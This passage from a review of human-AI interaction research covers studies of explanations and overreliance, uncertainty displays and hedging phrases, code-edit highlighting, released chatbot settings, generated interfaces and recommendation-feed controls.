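This is a problem for studies that rely on ratings. In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), people who could explore counterfactuals reported more trust and better understanding than people given static explanations. The paper presents this as a promising way to make AI trustworthy. But participants also accepted a deliberately worse AI more readily if they could interpret or challenge its reasoning, which is a reason to worry about the method.

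### Why understanding may not improve reliance

Even a good understanding of a model helps people reject its bad advice only if they have information the model lacks. Suppose a loan officer knows the lender's rule well enough to predict every decision. If an applicant with a good income and a credit history is secretly about to lose their job, the officer will make the same mistake as the model. But if an applicant has no credit history because they have just arrived from abroad, the officer can see why the model rejected them and has a good reason to overrule it.

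Participants in these experiments rarely had such knowledge. They saw the same few details as the model, and most were not loan officers or judges, so learning how the model reasons may mainly have taught them to reason as it does. The loan experiment is consistent with this. People whose chosen features matched the AI's more closely made more accurate decisions overall, but they were less likely to stick to a correct answer when the AI was wrong. People who felt that the explanations had helped them understand which features were important were also less likely to stick to a correct answer in those cases, and they were no more accurate overall. These are correlations, so they don't show that understanding caused the overreliance.

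A fairer test of what-if tools would give them to professionals who know things about a case that aren't in the data. It could also let people act on what they find, since participants in most of these experiments could edit a hypothetical applicant but not correct the model. Raees and Papangelis note that research on reliance has paid little attention to people's ability to change or contest an AI's advice.

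A simpler improvement would be to have users guess the new prediction before a what-if tool shows it, then show them how many of their guesses have been right. In the larger study by Chromik and colleagues, participants lost their false confidence only when they saw their scores at the end. A loan officer with a running score would discover any overconfidence much earlier, although the score would measure only how well they could predict the model, not how often the model was right.

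## Experiments on showing uncertainty

Uncertainty displays are meant to show how likely an output is to be wrong, which a what-if tool can't do. Most experiments on them compare answers with and without a display, rather than comparing chat with other interfaces.

### Where the numbers come from

The cheapest estimates use the token probabilities that a language model computes as it writes. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, turned these into a score for each word. Suppose a model writes the name of a drug in three pieces, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. The software averages the logarithms of the three numbers and converts the result back into a probability:

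(ln 0.9 + ln 0.8 + ln 0.5) / 3 ≈ −0.34

e^−0.34 ≈ 0.71

It then displays an uncertainty of 1 − 0.71 = 0.29. The 0.71 is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the word's three pieces, which is the cube root of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5. The product itself, 0.36, is the probability of the whole word, but using it would tend to make long words look uncertain simply because they have more pieces.

Another method is to prompt the model for a confidence percentage. This works with any chatbot and can cover a whole answer or one step of an argument. But the percentage is also generated text, and it tends to be too high.

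Software can also ask a model the same question many times and measure how often the answers agree. If eight out of ten answers date a treaty to 1648, the agreement is 80%. *RELIC* (Cheng, Sachan and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to long answers, such as biographies. It generates several versions of an answer and shows how consistent each claim in the main version is with the others. A user who doubts a claim can open the passages that support or contradict it. This is more useful than a percentage alone, because a conflicting date gives the user something specific to look up. But generating many answers takes more computing, and the method misses any mistake that the model makes every time.

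### Why an unlikely word may be true

A token's probability depends on wording as well as facts. A model could begin its answer about the treaty with "It", "The" or "Signed", so each of these words might have a low probability even if the model never gets the date wrong. Conversely, a false date that appears throughout the training data may have a very high probability.

Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* that the same thing happens in programming. When a program needs a new variable, many names would do, so whichever one the model picks has a fairly low probability. A programmer who sees the name highlighted may look for a bug that isn't there.

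Calibration can correct scores that are too high or too low on average. If answers marked "90%" are right only 70% of the time, the software can mark them "70%" instead. Someone has to check a large set of answers to work out the correction, and the correction may not hold for other subjects.

A perfectly calibrated display can still be unhelpful. A system that is right 70% of the time could mark every answer "70%" and be perfectly calibrated, but users couldn't tell from the display which answers to check.

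### Catching a bus

People can make good use of uncertainty when the probabilities are sound. *When(ish) is My Bus?* (Kay, Kola and colleagues, 2016) presents a display called a quantile dot plot, designed for an app that predicts bus arrivals. In a plot with 20 dots, each dot on the timeline stands for a 5% chance that the bus will come at about that time. Vega's *Quantile Dot Plot Example*, a demonstration of charting software, explains that someone willing to miss the bus 2 times out of 20 can count two dots from the left and get to the stop at that time. They can also drag a marker across the example's chart to explore other levels of risk.

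Kay and colleagues found that people's estimates of probabilities varied somewhat less with dots than with a smooth curve. *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (Fernandes, Walls and colleagues, 2018) then tested whether the dots led to better decisions. Each of 408 people decided 40 times when to leave for the bus, using one of ten displays. In one scenario, they earned 8 coins for every minute of television they watched at home and 14 for every minute at brunch with friends, but lost 14 for every minute they waited at the stop. The coins counted towards a cash bonus. After each decision, participants saw when the bus had come and how much they had earned.

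By the end of the experiment, people who saw a 50-dot plot made decisions worth an average of 97% of the best possible payoff, about 5 percentage points more than people who saw only a single predicted time. The dot-plot group's decisions were also more consistent. A curve showing the chance of still catching the bus at each moment worked nearly as well.

Written probabilities were less dependable. Each message gave a time and the chance that the bus would arrive then or later. Messages based on an 85% chance helped little more than showing no uncertainty, while those based on 60% or 99% worked better. A single sentence gives the probability for only one time, which may not be the one the person needs.

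This experiment was unusually favourable to uncertainty displays. The displayed probabilities came from a model based on real buses in Seattle, and the software used the same probabilities to simulate arrivals, so the display was perfectly calibrated. Participants also learned the outcome of each decision immediately. Someone who asks a chatbot a medical question usually gets neither perfectly calibrated probabilities nor immediate feedback.

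### Hedging in words

A chatbot can also express uncertainty in ordinary language. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, had 404 people answer medical questions with or without the help of a fictional AI search engine. When the search engine's answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...", people had less confidence in it, agreed with it less often and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases, such as "It's not clear, but...", had weaker effects.

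This result is a point in favour of chat, because a first-person phrase made people more careful without any special control or chart. Ghosh and colleagues worry, by contrast, that chat's conversational form gives answers false authority.

The difficulty is choosing the phrase. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer after reading different introductions to it:

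| Introduction | People relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

"Pretty sure" and "pretty confident" mean almost the same thing, yet they differ by 32 percentage points. "Pretty sure" also made people more cautious than "I would answer", which mentions no level of confidence. A model that switched between these phrases for variety would change people's decisions for no good reason.

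### Three ways to mark a medical answer

Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether more detailed displays work better. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions, each with an answer from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Half of the model's answers were right. Participants had at least an undergraduate degree but did not work in medicine. Before choosing between two possible answers to each question, they could follow links in the model's answer or search the web.

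Everyone read the same answers, but each of the four groups of 48 saw a different display:

- One group saw no sign of uncertainty.
- A second group saw a red bar for the whole answer, based on a percentage the model had given when asked.
- A third group saw a diagram of the reasoning, which linked the main claim to arguments for and against it. Each part had its own percentage, again from the model.
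- The last group saw red shading behind individual words, based on the token probabilities described earlier. They could point to a word to see its exact score, and use a threshold to limit the highlighting to words above a chosen level of uncertainty.

Asterisks mark significant differences from the group without a display:

| | No display | Whole answer | Reasoning steps | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
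| Agreed with the AI | 67% | 66% | 67% | 73%* |
| Agreed when it was right | 83% | 77% | 82% | 89% |
| Agreed when it was wrong | 52% | 55% | 52% | 57% |
| Answered correctly | 66% | 62% | 65% | 65% |
| Confidence in own answer, out of 5 | 4.25 | 4.09* | 3.96* | 4.16 |

Shading the words raised people's agreement with the AI by about six points both when it was right and when it was wrong, so accuracy didn't improve. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the shading provides "local reassurance". Most words in a fluent answer are fairly likely, so people may take the unshaded ones as confirmed. Some participants said the shading helped them decide what to check, while others called it "visual noise".

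The bar and the diagram didn't change how often people agreed with the AI, but they made people less confident in their own answers. Some loss of confidence was reasonable, since these groups got more than a third of the questions wrong. But being less confident didn't help them choose better answers.

The diagram also reduced outside checking. People who saw it followed links for 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who saw no display, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. They also said more often that they had relied on the AI. They may have treated the diagram as a substitute for checking.

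People with the diagram may have been skipping mainly unnecessary searches, since they searched for 34% of the questions the AI got wrong but only 16% of those it got right. The size of the drop in link-following is uncertain, because a separate analysis in the paper gives much lower rates for this group, 12% when the AI was right and 20% when it was wrong.

None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. One likely reason is that the model often expressed high confidence in wrong answers. Another is that people couldn't always find the right answer by checking. One participant reported verifying the answers carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half right. Many people in the group without a display also checked the answers because they already knew that AI makes mistakes, so the displays had less room to improve accuracy.

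The experiment can't show whether the level of detail caused the differences, because the source of the estimates changed along with the display. Red shading on a word meant the model might easily have written a different one, while a long red bar meant the model had reported low confidence. The researchers argue that each level of detail needs its own method in practice, and they checked the displays for obvious contradictions. Their comparison is useful to a designer choosing among these three displays. A fairer test would use one set of estimates for all three, for example by combining the scores for individual claims into a score for the whole answer.

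The rise in agreement is also barely statistically significant. The researchers compared three displays with the baseline on about ten outcomes, so one or two differences of this size would probably appear by chance.

### Marking what needs to change

Vasconcelos and colleagues had already found problems with marking unlikely tokens. They asked 30 programmers to correct code written by Codex, an early OpenAI programming model. Each programmer had up to ten minutes for each of three tasks. The code had no highlights in one task, the software highlighted unlikely tokens in another, and it highlighted tokens that programmers would probably need to edit in the third.

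To predict the edits, the researchers had asked nine other programmers to fix the same code, with six working on each task. The software highlighted every token that at least four of the six had changed. Both kinds of highlighting covered about 200 characters in total.

| | No highlights | Unlikely tokens | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time (minutes) | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Reached the time limit | 70% | 70% | 44% |
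| Tests passed by the finished code | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Usefulness of highlights, out of 7 | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |

Highlighting unlikely tokens didn't help on any of these measures. In one task, it missed obvious errors, such as commands from another programming language. In another, it highlighted correct words such as "class" and "return". One programmer said there were so many highlights that "it was noise, so I completely ignored it".

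People worked significantly faster with the likely edits highlighted than with the unlikely tokens highlighted. They also added significantly less code than they did without highlights, but the time they saved fell just short of significance. The differences in tests passed weren't significant either, which is unsurprising with 30 people and so many unfinished tasks.

Programmers changed 65% of the tokens highlighted as likely edits, but only 47% of the same tokens when they weren't highlighted. For unlikely tokens, the figures were 26% and 23%. So the highlights affected what programmers edited mainly when they pointed to a plausible problem.

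This comparison favors the edit highlights because the software had data on how people fixed exactly this code. A real product would have to predict edits to code that nobody had corrected yet. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest training it on records of programmers' past edits, but similar records may be harder to obtain for medical answers or essays.

Better highlights could also encourage people to stop too soon. In one task, the only highlight was on an unnecessary zero. Deleting it made the code pass all the tests but left it wrong for one unusual input. Three of the nine people with this highlight submitted the faulty version, compared with two of the 11 without highlights, and those with the highlight submitted it sooner. The groups were too small to show that the highlight caused the mistake, but the result resembles that of the loan experiment described earlier, in which people given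 explanations followed more of the AI's errors.

### Choosing what to check

Several programmers complained that highlights didn't show what might be wrong or what to do about it. Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to solve this problem for long answers with *U-Lens*, which lists doubtful passages in order of priority. Clicking on one opens a card that explains the doubt, describes what evidence might settle it and suggests an action, such as searching the web or asking another model. Users can set a threshold to hide low-priority passages, and ask for simpler explanations if they don't know the subject.

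The priorities come from a calibrated score. The researchers collected 7,059 passages from 150 AI-written answers and had GPT-5.4 check them with web searches. They then trained a simple statistical model to predict how likely each passage was to be supported, using signals recorded while the AI wrote the answer. A passage with an 80% chance of support gets a priority of 0.2.

The system also looks for passages that seem to conflict. In an earlier study by the same researchers, a reader wondered how an object observed in 1054 could have been "first detected" in 1968. Both passages may be correct in such cases, so the system presents the conflict as something to reconcile, not as a proven error.

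Eighteen people aged 18 to 26 tested U-Lens against a simpler display, which labelled each sentence as having low, medium or high support. Both displays used the same statistical model. Participants imagined they were checking an AI-written text before giving it to a teammate, and could check only five passages.

| | U-Lens | Sentence labels |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the whole task (minutes) | 22.3 | 28.8 |
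| Checks spent on passages without errors, out of 5 | 0.13 | 1.75 |
| Correct judgements about the passages checked | 72.5% | 62.5% |
| Mental demand, out of 7 | 3.9 | 5.6 |
| Quality of the final note to the teammate, out of 5 | 3.6 | 2.8 |

All these differences were significant except the one in correct judgements. People found errors much more easily with U-Lens, but often couldn't confirm them. Nearly every passage they checked with it contained an error, so if they had called all five wrong, they would have been right about 97% of the time. With the sentence labels, the same strategy would have scored 65%, slightly more than they achieved. Participants could also judge a claim unverifiable, which may account for some of the shortfall.

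The results don't show which feature helped. U-Lens ranked passages, marked smaller pieces of text, explained the doubts and suggested actions, while the simpler display did none of these. The ranking probably accounts for much of the time saved, since 16 participants said they used the list, scores or highlights to decide where to start. They followed the suggested action in only 43 of 90 checks, although some said the cards helped them phrase a search or a question.

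Thirteen participants said U-Lens drew their attention to details they would normally have assumed were correct, such as a person's birthplace. But some worried about errors it hadn't marked. One said that if a sentence had no mark, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". Others found that jumping between marked passages gave them a fragmented understanding of the text, and one felt that part of their thinking "had been handed over".

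Those worries point to a gap in the measurements. Counting errors among the five passages people chose to check gives a system credit for pointing to definite errors but doesn't penalise it for leaving a serious error unmarked. A stricter test would count the errors still in the text when the teammate received it.

### Thresholds and proposed displays

An adjustable threshold lets people choose how many warnings they see. The programmers who worked with Codex asked for one, and both U-Lens and the medical display with shaded words included one. None of these experiments compared the same display with and without a threshold, so they don't show how much it helps.

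Choosing a threshold involves the same trade-off as setting a comment filter. Suppose an answer contains 20 claims, four of them false. A low threshold might mark ten claims, including all four false ones, while a high threshold might mark three, including two of the false ones. The high threshold gives users fewer true claims to check but leaves two false claims unmarked. Users can count the warnings but not the unmarked errors, so they may well prefer a setting that makes the answer look cleaner. A designer could reduce this danger by stating how many errors each setting missed in tests.

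Some newer displays still need experiments with users. *LLM-FACETS* (Lucas, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for people who audit language models, including those who can't program. The tool colours each token by its probability, from dark green for 0.8 or more to red for less than 0.2, and shows the alternatives when the user points to a token. In the earlier example, the first two pieces of the drug's name would be dark green and the last would be yellow.

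The researchers checked that the tool computed standard measures of text quality correctly and described how three imaginary users might work with it. They did not show that auditors find more errors with the colours. Their suggestion that made-up claims are more likely around low-probability tokens is doubtful as a general rule, given the results when programmers saw unlikely tokens highlighted. Dark green is a particularly risky colour for likely words, because people could easily take it to mean that a statement is true.

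*Human-AI Chain-of-Thought* (Conklin and North, 2026) describes 15 possible ways to interact with a model's reasoning. A "hesitation ribbon" would show token uncertainty beside the text. Another display would generate many answers and show how many reached each conclusion. A third would initially hide some details, depending on the model's confidence. Some of these ideas have appeared in other tools, but most are proposals for Conklin and North's own workspace.

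One of their proposals would rank the steps in an argument by multiplying the uncertainty of each step by the importance of the conclusions that depend on it. Suppose ten equally important conclusions in a report on a company depend on a sales assumption with an uncertainty score of 0.1. The assumption's priority is 0.1 × 10 = 1. A side remark with an uncertainty of 0.5 that affects only one such conclusion gets 0.5, so the user would check the sales assumption first, even though it is less doubtful.

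Ranking steps by a formula that combines uncertainty and importance makes sense when people have time for only a few checks, but the software might misjudge which conclusions depend on which steps. Conklin and North call the formula a design hypothesis and propose testing it against rankings based on uncertainty alone or importance alone. They are also evaluating the workspace against ordinary chat and chat that displays the model's reasoning. The evaluation will include correct and incorrect advice, and will separately count how often people accept incorrect advice and reject correct advice.

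## What released products and their users show

Nearly all the interfaces described so far are research prototypes. The controls AI companies have released are mostly simpler and usually sit beside or inside a chat window instead of replacing it.

### Settings for tone and effort

On 19 December 2025, OpenAI added settings to ChatGPT for warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emoji. Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* reports that they came about a month after a separate menu for "base style and tone" gained options such as "Professional" and "Quirky". Each new setting has three positions, "More", "Default" and "Less", but TechRadar's reviewer would have preferred sliders (*ChatGPT's new personality settings let you pick the vibe*).

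The friendliness slider that Zhang and colleagues built changes one draft, but these ChatGPT settings affect the current chat and every new one. OpenAI's help page *Characteristics in ChatGPT* illustrates them with a request for tips on preparing for a job interview. The answer begins "You've got this" with more warmth and "Preparation should include company research" with less. OpenAI says that turning warmth down should leave the answer as long and complete as before. It doesn't say the same about turning warmth up, and its warmer example omits two steps that the cooler one includes, researching the company and confirming the logistics. These examples are only illustrations, but a real answer that changed in this way would have the kind of side effect that Chang and colleagues measured.

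The menus don't show everything that affects the tone. OpenAI explains that saved memories and instructions typed during the conversation can override the chosen personality. Someone who selects "Friendly" and gets stiff replies may have forgotten telling ChatGPT months ago that they like a serious manner. Reddy's complaint about forgotten filters in a data analysis also applies to ChatGPT, even though it has a settings menu.

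OpenAI also continues to teach people to customise ChatGPT in words. Its guide *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026), published almost four months after the new settings, presents two methods, written instructions and memory.

Other controls change the work that goes into an answer. In September 2025, ChatGPT gained a menu that lets users set how long the model reasons before it replies. Such effort selectors trade speed for thoroughness, but users can't tell whether a longer wait improved the answer without also trying the faster setting. In Google's NotebookLM, launched in 2023, users choose which of their documents the answers draw on, so they can check the answers against those documents. Anthropic's Claude Design comes closest to direct manipulation, because users can edit the generated design itself.

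None of these companies appears to have published figures on how many people change such settings or later change them back. OpenAI's warmth menu shows that the company expected some demand for it, but not that people use it.

### Options that fit the request

Microsoft's *Promptions*, which grew out of the experiment by Drosos and colleagues, lets developers add controls that vary with each request. When a user types a prompt, the software makes an extra call to a language model, which proposes options based on the prompt and the conversation so far. These appear in the chat as radio buttons, checkboxes or switches, already set to values that suit the prompt. The model then writes an answer based on the prompt and the settings, and rewrites it whenever the user changes a setting. The initial values show the user some of the assumptions behind the first answer.

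The experiment had no plain chat condition, so it doesn't support Microsoft's claim that steering an ordinary chatbot in the same ways would take much more effort.

Some chatbots now use similar controls to ask questions. In *The Most Exciting Development in GenUI* (2026), Kate Moran of the Nielsen Norman Group, a usability consultancy, describes buttons, form fields and checkboxes that the model adds to a conversation as needed. *The Blank Canvas Paradox*, a set of slides by elbonsai, summarises Moran's comparison of several products. Perplexity asked its follow-up questions as text, so users had to read the options, remember them and type their choice, which Moran called "error-prone and cognitively taxing". She found Claude's clickable questions "substantially faster and easier". These are an experienced evaluator's observations, and the slides give no timings or number of users.

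Clickable questions could also make it harder for users to object to a chatbot's answer. Ghosh and colleagues argue that when a chatbot ends its reply with several next steps, the choice gives users an illusion of agency, because it steers them away from disputing what the chatbot just said. Adding a "That's wrong" button would make objecting easier.

Another danger is that the right option may be missing. Xie and Xie (2026), in *Software as Content*, discuss GenerativeGUI, a 2025 system by Hojo and colleagues that adds newly generated controls to each turn of a chat. In a user study, the controls reduced mental demand and saved time compared with text alone. But they could make the exchange less effective when the options were too limited. Someone planning a holiday who is asked to choose between "beach", "city" and "mountains" may never mention that they want to visit their aunt. A text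 box beside the buttons would let them say so, although people in a hurry may still click the closest match.

### Forms filled from a database

An AI agent can avoid leaving out some options by looking up what is available before it asks the user. *When Interfaces Speak*, published in October 2026, presents a system that does this for tasks such as booking flights. One model searches the airline's records for suitable flights. Another writes code for a form that lists them, fills in what the user has already said and asks only for what is still unknown. After the user submits the form, the first model makes the booking.

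Six reviewers tested the forms on 100 tasks. For each task, three used a form, and the other three got the same information as text and typed their replies. Tasks took an average of 1.2 exchanges with forms and 3.4 with text. In 85 of the 100 tasks, a majority of the reviewers who used the form found the delay acceptable.

The reduction in exchanges is less impressive than it sounds. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) counts a submitted form as one exchange, however many fields the user fills in, and reports no comparison of the total time each method took. The researchers also chose only tasks for which four models had produced working forms in all three attempts. This made the comparison with text cleaner but excluded cases where the form was broken.

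Broken forms were common in a separate test with simulated users. Of 1,200 attempts by four models, 800 failed, and in 52% of the failures the simulated user never managed to use the form properly. The simulated user may have caused some of these failures, but the form clearly caused others. One task required the user to choose two hotels, but the form allowed only one. Another form had the cabin class fixed at "Economy" for a traveller who needed "Premium Economy", which the traveller could have typed in a chat.

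Even so, the forms did slightly better than text overall. With Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model from July 2026, 32% of attempts succeeded with forms, compared with 28% to 29% with three text-based systems, though the systems differed in more than the interface. These success rates are low partly because the test required the final database to match the expected one exactly, so even listing items in a different order could count as a failure. Training helped much more than switching from text to forms. A small open model succeeded in 3% of attempts before the researchers trained it for these tasks and 36% afterwards, so many of the faults are probably fixable.

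### A web page instead of a paragraph

Some systems go further and generate a whole interface in place of a written answer. Google's version writes the code for a web page with pictures and working controls. When asked to explain fractals, it made a page with sliders that let the reader build a snowflake shape step by step. An early version of its instructions required an interactive application even for simple questions, so "What's the time?" would produce a working clock.

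Google released its research paper in November 2025, on the day it launched its Gemini 3 Pro model. In *Generative UI from Gemini 3 Pro*, Nielsen credits the launch with making generated interfaces mainstream.

In *Generative UI*, Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues (2026) asked raters to compare these pages with the usual chatbot format of text with headings, lists and tables. They used 92 prompts that people had sent to a public chatbot-comparison site and 100 that the researchers had chosen themselves. Raters also compared the generated pages, which took a minute or two to make, with pages that freelance web developers had spent about three to five hours building for each prompt. For the prompts from the public site, raters preferred the developer's page half the time and the generated page 35% of the time, and had no preference in the rest.

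Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Interfaces for Language Models*, built a similar system with Claude 3.7, an older Anthropic model. The system first plans the screens and how each control should respond, then writes the code. A language model scores the result out of 100, and the system rewrites the page until it scores at least 90 or five rounds are complete. In the main test, 428 regular chatbot users judged answers to 100 questions. In another test, 76 people compared answers to 380 questions of their own.

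| Comparison with a text answer | Preferred the generated interface | Preferred the text |
|---|---|---|
| Leviathan and colleagues, public prompts | 82.8% | 13.9% |
| Leviathan and colleagues, chosen prompts | 90.5% | 6.5% |
| Chen and colleagues, text by Claude 3.7 | 84% | 12% |
| Chen and colleagues, text by GPT-4o | 69% | 30% |
| Chen and colleagues, people's own questions | 50.8% | 41.1% |

The generated interface's lead seems to depend heavily on the choice of questions. Leviathan and colleagues chose some prompts that a paragraph of text could not satisfy, such as "maze generator and solver" and "robot vs robot boxing game", but they also included "is 897 prime?", for which "No, it's divisible by 3" would be enough. In the main test by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 wrote the questions, and about half were for interactive tasks. When people brought their own questions, including personal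 and emotional ones, the generated interface's lead shrank to about ten percentage points.

The 84% figure probably also exaggerates the advantage over Claude's usual answers. In 26% of its text answers, Claude had put some of the content, such as a document or a small program, in a separate panel. The researchers removed these panels to leave only text, which may have made some answers incomplete. This could partly explain why Claude's text did so much worse than GPT-4o's.

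Leviathan and colleagues showed raters pages generated in advance, so the raters didn't experience the delay. Chen and colleagues' system could take several minutes. Someone who would choose the fractal page over a good written explanation when both are ready might not choose it if the explanation arrived in five seconds and the page took longer.

People's preference for an interface is also weak evidence that it helps them. A person may enjoy the snowflake sliders without understanding fractals any better, and neither team tested what people learned. Chen and colleagues found that raters often described the generated interfaces as more professional and authoritative, even when they thought both answers were reasonable. The researchers warn that a polished appearance could make people overconfident in wrong information. The false authority that Ghosh and colleagues attribute to chat might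 be even greater on a well-designed web page.

### After the novelty wears off

There is little evidence about what happens when people use generated interfaces for real work. In *TaskArtisan*, Chen and Pavel (2026) had 12 people compare a chatbot with a tool for generating and connecting small analysis widgets, so that one widget's output could feed into others. The widgets made the work clearer and better presented, but were more rigid and created new difficulties with prompting. Hutchins and colleagues expected this rigidity in any interface fitted closely to one task. Generating a new widget for each task was supposed to avoid the problem, but the user then has to describe the widget they need.

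In a blog post, ajing (2026), a developer who released a product with generated widgets, reports expecting people to prefer tapping buttons to typing, but finding that the widgets were rarely more helpful. According to the post, the "wow factor" of an animated sorting algorithm soon fades, and people then often get more use from a few lines of code they can copy and run. This is one developer's impression, without figures, but it describes repeated use, which the rating studies didn't measure.

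Users who rarely adjust a generated interface may still be unhappy with it. Kim, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitive User Interfaces*, showed ten people interfaces generated with Claude for learning about credit scores, writing a cover letter and planning an event. When asked what they would change, the participants made 332 requests and often disagreed about the same item. One person wanted to click into a pie chart of the event's budget for more detail, while another wanted a plain list instead because "what to buy matters, not percentages".

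Participants gave two main reasons for not asking unprompted for such changes. A polished interface looked finished, so it didn't occur to them that they could alter it. They also feared that a request to change one part would change everything else, as some chat users had found in the app-design experiment.

Kim and colleagues built a prototype that first shows a rough sketch and offers other layouts, then marks the parts of the finished interface that the user can change. Twelve people tried it, and three more used it for three days. Their responses to these invitations depended more on the person than on the task. A company that adds such invitations to a product may therefore need another setting that lets users reduce them.

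### What happened with recommendation feeds

Social media companies have offered controls over automated systems for much longer than chatbot makers have, and researchers have tested some of them. The Mozilla Foundation's *Does This Button Work?* (2022) examined YouTube's buttons for rejecting recommendations. Mozilla had 22,722 volunteers install a browser extension that added its own button for rejecting videos. The extension randomly assigned volunteers to groups, and pressing the button sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback, depending on the group, or nothing in the control group. The researchers then measured how often YouTube recommended videos similar to the rejected ones.

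"Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of these unwanted recommendations, and removing a video from the watch history prevented 29%. "Dislike" prevented only 12%, and "Not interested" 11%. YouTube objected that its controls deliberately don't block whole topics, because blocking them could create echo chambers. The policy is defensible, but someone who clicks "Not interested" on a video about a war may well expect to see fewer videos about the war. Like the "deference" control described earlier, the button had a misleading label.

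Even sliders that work can be hard to set. In *Personalizing Content Moderation on Social Media* (2023), Jhaver and colleagues interviewed 24 social media users about mock-ups of word filters, on/off switches and sliders for how much toxic content to allow. A slider offers more choice than a switch, but users can't choose sensibly between levels without knowing what the platform counts as toxic and what each level would remove. Showing examples at each level would help, as the preview did in the comment-filter experiment. The researchers also point out that platforms hand the work of choosing settings over to their users.

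People may appreciate a control even if it doesn't work. Vaccaro, Huang and colleagues tested this in *The Illusion of Control* (2018), using an experimental social media feed with settings for what it showed. For some people the settings worked, and for others they had random effects. People were more satisfied with the feed when it had settings, whether or not the settings worked. When the feed didn't behave as they expected, they often blamed themselves. The researchers also asked how people managed their real feeds, and found that using the platforms' settings made little difference to their satisfaction. Many scrolled quickly past what they didn't want to see.

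ChatGPT's warmth setting could easily have a similar placebo effect. ChatGPT's answers vary in warmth anyway, and a user who has just chosen "More" will probably notice the friendly ones. A survey showing that people like the setting would therefore be weak evidence that it works. OpenAI could learn more from how often people who use the setting still type requests such as "be less gushing".

The same doubt applies to the experiments in which people said that sliders and other widgets gave them more control than chat. None of those experiments included a group whose widgets did nothing, so a placebo effect may account for part of the difference in reported control. Such an effect is much less likely to explain the time people saved with DirectGPT, or the small advantage that texts made with widgets had in blind ratings.
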